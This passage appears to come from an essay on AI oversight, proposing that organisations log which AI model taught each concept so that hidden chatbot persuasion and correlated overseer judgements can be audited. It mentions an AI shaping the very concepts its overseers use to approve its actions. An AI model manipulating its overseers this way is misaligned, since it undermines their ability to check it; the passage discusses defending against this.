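Finally, an organisation can record which model taught each concept, with which examples, who checked it and which cases remain unsettled. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so outsiders can look for it by comparing its answers to the same prompts over time. They could audit saved lessons in the same way. A record would also help prevent the double counting in Qiu and colleagues' model. When four overseers agree that an action is reversible, the record can show whether their judgements are independent. If all four learned the word "reversible" from the AI that proposed the action, the organisation should ask someone who didn't.
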